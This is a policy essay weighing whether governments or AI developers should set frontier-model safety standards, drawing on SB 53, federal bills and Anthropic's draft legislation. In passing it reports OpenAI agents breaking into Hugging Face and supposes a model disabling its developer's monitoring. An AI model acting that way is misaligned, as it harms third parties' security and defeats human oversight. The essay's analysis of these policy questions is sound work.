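How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it specifies. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that lawmakers can define frontier models too broadly, which burdens fairly harmless ones, or too narrowly. A definition can also become too narrow over time. On Ball's estimate, algorithmic efficiency improves by 400% a year, which means that the same computation goes five times as far. After two years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations to train would take

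10^26 / (5 × 5) = 4 × 10^24

which is below not only the American threshold but the European one.

This is a good argument against fixed numbers, but SB 53 depends on one. Any law that requires developers to document something must define which developers it covers, so a duty to document also needs updating. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to let an agency make the updates. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI points out that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix its own mistakes, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when everyone agrees it should.

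Agencies can also be slow, as the EU's late technical standards showed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. If major models come out about every 110 days, an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues, about five would be released in that time. A developer can revise its own framework in an afternoon. But quick revisions help only if they improve the framework, and Zhu found that most material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

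Some rules are likely to last much longer than others. A rule that a model must score below 20% on a particular benchmark may be useless within a year, but a rule that developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use it widely would have been sensible in 2023 and still is. The concern that standards become outdated is therefore a reason to be careful about what they specify, but only a weak reason to have none.

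### Early mistakes and small firms

The worry about entrenchment is harder to answer. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too soon may lock in policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. Suppose a regulator had required developers early on to train models to refuse questions about pathogens. Developers would have spent their safety budgets on refusals, and a company with a better idea, such as removing the dangerous material from the training data, would have had to pay for both.

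But leaving the content to developers can also entrench poor practice. Three states have now copied the safety framework, a document that companies invented before anybody knew whether it worked. Singer and colleagues themselves expect California's early implementation choices to shape how the state manages risk for years. Waiting for better evidence also makes less sense if the law does not produce any, which is another reason to prefer a duty to document over no duty.

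The burden on small firms comes mainly from fixed costs. If compliance takes a team costing $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, warns in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that publishing detailed reports could impose heavy burdens and expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. It was criticising SB 53, so the objection applies to a duty to document as well as to set standards.

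Legislators usually respond by exempting small firms. In the original July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, requirements varied with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". This mostly answers the objection about cost, but a start-up with little revenue and a lot of investment could train a model just as dangerous as Google's and escape most of SB 53's duties.

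Exemptions may also protect small firms less than they appear to. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that companies will routinely be expected to have transparency reports and risk assessments when they sell their products, raise money or seek to be acquired. A start-up might then need these documents to win a contract, although no law requires them. On the other hand, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have helped innovation by making it clearer who is liable for what. That may be less true of AI, because aircraft engineers have a much better idea of what a safe product looks like.

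### Reputation, liability and informal control

If reputation and liability were enough to make developers careful, the state might not need to require anything. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argued in a comment that labs that are safe, and that investors and insurers credibly see as safe, should pay less for capital and insurance. But investors cannot reward a company for tests that nobody outside it can confirm, so a duty to disclose would probably make this market discipline work better.

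Courts can hold a developer liable even if nobody wrote a rule in advance. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent even if it did exactly what its competitors did. A jury might also use a voluntary guide, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to decide what was reasonable.

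Even if the state imposes no duty, a court may eventually set a standard for developers. But it would do so only after the harm, and a developer that has caused a catastrophe may not be able to pay. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, adds that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies. Defenders of discretion can reply that Congress could strengthen liability without telling companies how to manage risk. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would seem to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but poorly for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about.

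The government can put pressure on developers even when they have no formal duty. The federal scheme for assessing frontier models is voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that officially only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow it. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test its model Fable and had received assurances that it was safe, but the government then restricted the model with export controls. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". It complained that officials justified the restriction with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation, and that nobody in the industry could have expected the penalty.

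A government worried about a dangerous model will probably act whether or not Congress has passed a law. With written rules, the company would at least know what it must show and have grounds for appeal if officials ignored them. This may be the best argument against leaving governance voluntary, since it should persuade people who distrust regulators.

Britain has avoided legislation for a different reason. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Even if he is right about development, British companies and public bodies still use models trained elsewhere. Without its own law, Britain would rely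 on American and European rules to make those models safe.

### The case for set standards

The opposing argument also has four main premises:

1. Developers have a conflict of interest when they decide how safe their models must be.
2. Competition punishes a developer that shows restraint alone.
3. Rules that developers write for themselves drift towards the weakest.
4. The state cannot enforce rules properly unless they have common content.

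Therefore, the state should set at least some of the standards itself.

In September 2026, ARI and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to adopt this conclusion. Their letter (ARI, 2026) asks Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a similar recommendation from a state report, written with advice from four outside experts, that California set baseline standards for all AI companies. Eight days earlier, Singer and colleagues had published their defence of letting companies design their own practices, although they also thought that SB 53 should not be the last word.

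Developers that set their own thresholds have a widely acknowledged conflict of interest. A strict threshold may force them to delay a product worth billions, so they have a reason to set a lax one. Cofone (2026) warns in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest.

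The best objection is that governments have conflicts of interest too. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. Developers can still influence a decision that the state makes, and large companies can afford more lobbyists than the public can. However, a legislature weakening a bill is easier to notice than a company choosing a lenient threshold in a private meeting. Voters can also vote out legislators, but not a company's safety committee.

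Sharma distrusts both companies and governments, so she would have the engineering profession write technical and ethical standards and enforce them on its members. Anyone building a commercial AI product would need a licence. Unlike an ordinary employee, a licensed engineer would have a reason to refuse a dangerous order, because she could lose her licence. But the engineer would still depend on a developer for her salary and perhaps her shares, and professions that police themselves can be slow to punish their members.

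### What Anthropic's change of policy shows about competition

Anthropic's main explanation for loosening its promise to pause was competition from less careful developers. Holden Karnofsky emphasised the pressure to declare that models can't do dangerous things. Competition increases that pressure, since a developer that pauses loses more when a rival is close behind. But even a monopolist would feel some of it, because any company loses money by holding back a finished product.

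A simple game shows why a common rule might help. Suppose two developers each have a risky model and can either delay it for more testing or release it now. The figures are invented profits in billions of dollars, with developer A's first.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by releasing early, and the same is true of B. So both release early and earn $2 billion each, although they would each have earned $3 billion if both had delayed. A law that fined either of them more than $1 billion for releasing early would make both better off.

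A duty to document would not help much here, because either developer could avoid a penalty by never promising to delay. Even if both had promised, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be a thousandth of what each would gain by breaking the promise.

Now suppose that customers dislike reckless companies, so a developer that releases alone earns $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion. Each developer would then prefer to delay if it were confident that the other would too. It would need only reliable information about its rival, which documents and independent checks might provide. Anthropic's new promise to match careful competitors makes sense in this second game, although the company will often lack the evidence to act on it. The case for the state setting standards is therefore stronger if the real situation resembles the first game, but nobody outside the companies knows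 which game it resembles.

A more cynical reading is that Anthropic wanted to drop an expensive promise and found a respectable reason. Its lobbying partly supports this view. A company held back mainly by careless rivals should want a rule that binds them all. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. To stop a dangerous release, the department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

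Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against it more than it worries about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. That fear is easy to understand after the export controls on Fable, and Anthropic can have it while also believing that competition puts developers who show restraint at a disadvantage. Hashim says the draft also had good provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. After critics attacked it, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

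The draft makes Anthropic's explanation about competition less convincing, because if competition kept a developer from pausing alone, that developer would have good reason to want a regulator that could make everyone pause. But the draft does not show that Anthropic was insincere about competition.

Some of the competition is also foreign. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but thinks structural constraints weaken the usual methods for regulating development at the global frontier. An American standard could solve the coordination problem between OpenAI and Anthropic and still leave both worried about a Chinese developer. That would be a good reason to avoid a standard that required a very long delay, but a weaker reason to avoid one that required a few weeks of testing, unless the race is so close that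 a few weeks would decide it.

### Drift and enforcement

Zhu's figures are the most obvious evidence that developers weaken the rules they write for themselves, but they are inconclusive because developers also added many new commitments. Publishing frameworks also creates some pressure to strengthen them, since a company can copy its competitors' best ideas and critics can embarrass it for having fewer.

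The better argument is that a developer could weaken its rules if it wanted to. ARI points out that SB 53 would let a large company dismiss catastrophic risks as unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its rules. The premise should therefore be that self-written rules can drift towards the weakest, not that they always do.

Laws can drift in the same way. ARI contrasted California's SB 53 with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature originally passed it, which would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York then rewrote the act to resemble California's weaker law. A supporter of set standards can reply that legislators made this change in public and can reverse it, and California now seems to be moving back towards stricter rules.

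The premise about enforcement is the strongest of the four. When each company writes its own rules, the attorney general has to interpret a different document in every case, and some will be too vague to enforce. The audits in Illinois will not solve this, because they will check each company against its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

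Requiring every developer to fill in the same form, without setting the safety rules, may be enough for some purposes. But if the state wants to stop a release, an official or judge needs some criterion for deciding that a model is too dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, a court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Hashim quotes, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Without a set standard, the result could depend largely on which judge heard the case.

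There is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so a numerical limit might be arbitrary. A standard could instead require things that officials can check, such as testing a model before staff use it, keeping it contained during tests and being able to shut it down. The Governor of California's announcement includes several requirements of this kind, among them independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and verified protocols for containing a model and shutting it down. Developers could still choose their own methods beyond that minimum. This would be closer to Braithwaite's original scheme, in which companies wrote the rules but the state could reject weak ones, than to a regulator designing every test.

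### What the pending proposals would set

Canada may soon consider the middle option. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes requiring companies to disclose their safety and escalation policies, without the state deciding what those policies contain. California already requires documentation, and most of the debate in the United States has moved on to what government should add.

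OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The request came a month after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face without triggering the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model that disabled the developer's own monitoring would not obviously count, although OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal security controls. The proposal would extend the duty to document and add one requirement set by the state, but developers would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

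In Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues say the proposals differ mainly in how much else the government would decide. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

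The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. The government would set standards that models must meet, and its own evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require a company to "specify" and "adhere to" bounds on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But the word "specify" suggests the company might write the first version of its own limit, so even the strictest federal proposal may keep some management-based regulation.

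A California bill would have the state set more of the content of developers' governance. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for research. The government would decide how the limits changed over time. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but says that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to support it. The risk of poor implementation remains, but he now thinks waiting is more dangerous.

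| Proposal | Nearest option | What somebody other than the developer would decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request to California | Duty to document | Which incidents developers must look for during training |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Duty to undergo evaluation, with no set standard | Whether to block a particular model, if Commerce persuades a court |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Duty to undergo evaluation, with no binding standard | Whether to block a dangerous model |
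| MONITOR Act | Set standard, applied through licences | Whether each advanced model may be released |
| SAFE AI Act | Set standard | What safety standards models must meet |
| California's November recommendation | Set standard | The baseline for every developer, and limits on AI that designs its own successors |
| SB 27 | Set standard | How much computing power may go to AI research, and how much money to safety |

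Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act do not fit neatly into any of the three options. Both would require outside evaluation and let the state stop a dangerous model, but neither defines "dangerous" for developers in advance. A licensing law could have the same fault. If officials under the MONITOR Act approved or refused models without published criteria, developers would face the uncertainty that the Cato Institute complained about, though the decisions would have a basis in statute.

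Federal law could also override state law, making a mistake about content harder to correct. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both have overridden state frontier laws such as SB 53. Anthropic's draft would also have prevented Commerce from setting standards in their place, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. This combination should be unattractive to anyone who worries about entrenching poor practice, whichever option they prefer. By contrast, none of the three proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

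That could change during negotiations. The president could also veto any bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration's preference for light regulation to limit what Congress can pass. One compromise would be the temporary override in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would override state laws on model development for three years. At one major release every 110 days, a weak federal standard would still govern about ten releases before the states could act again.
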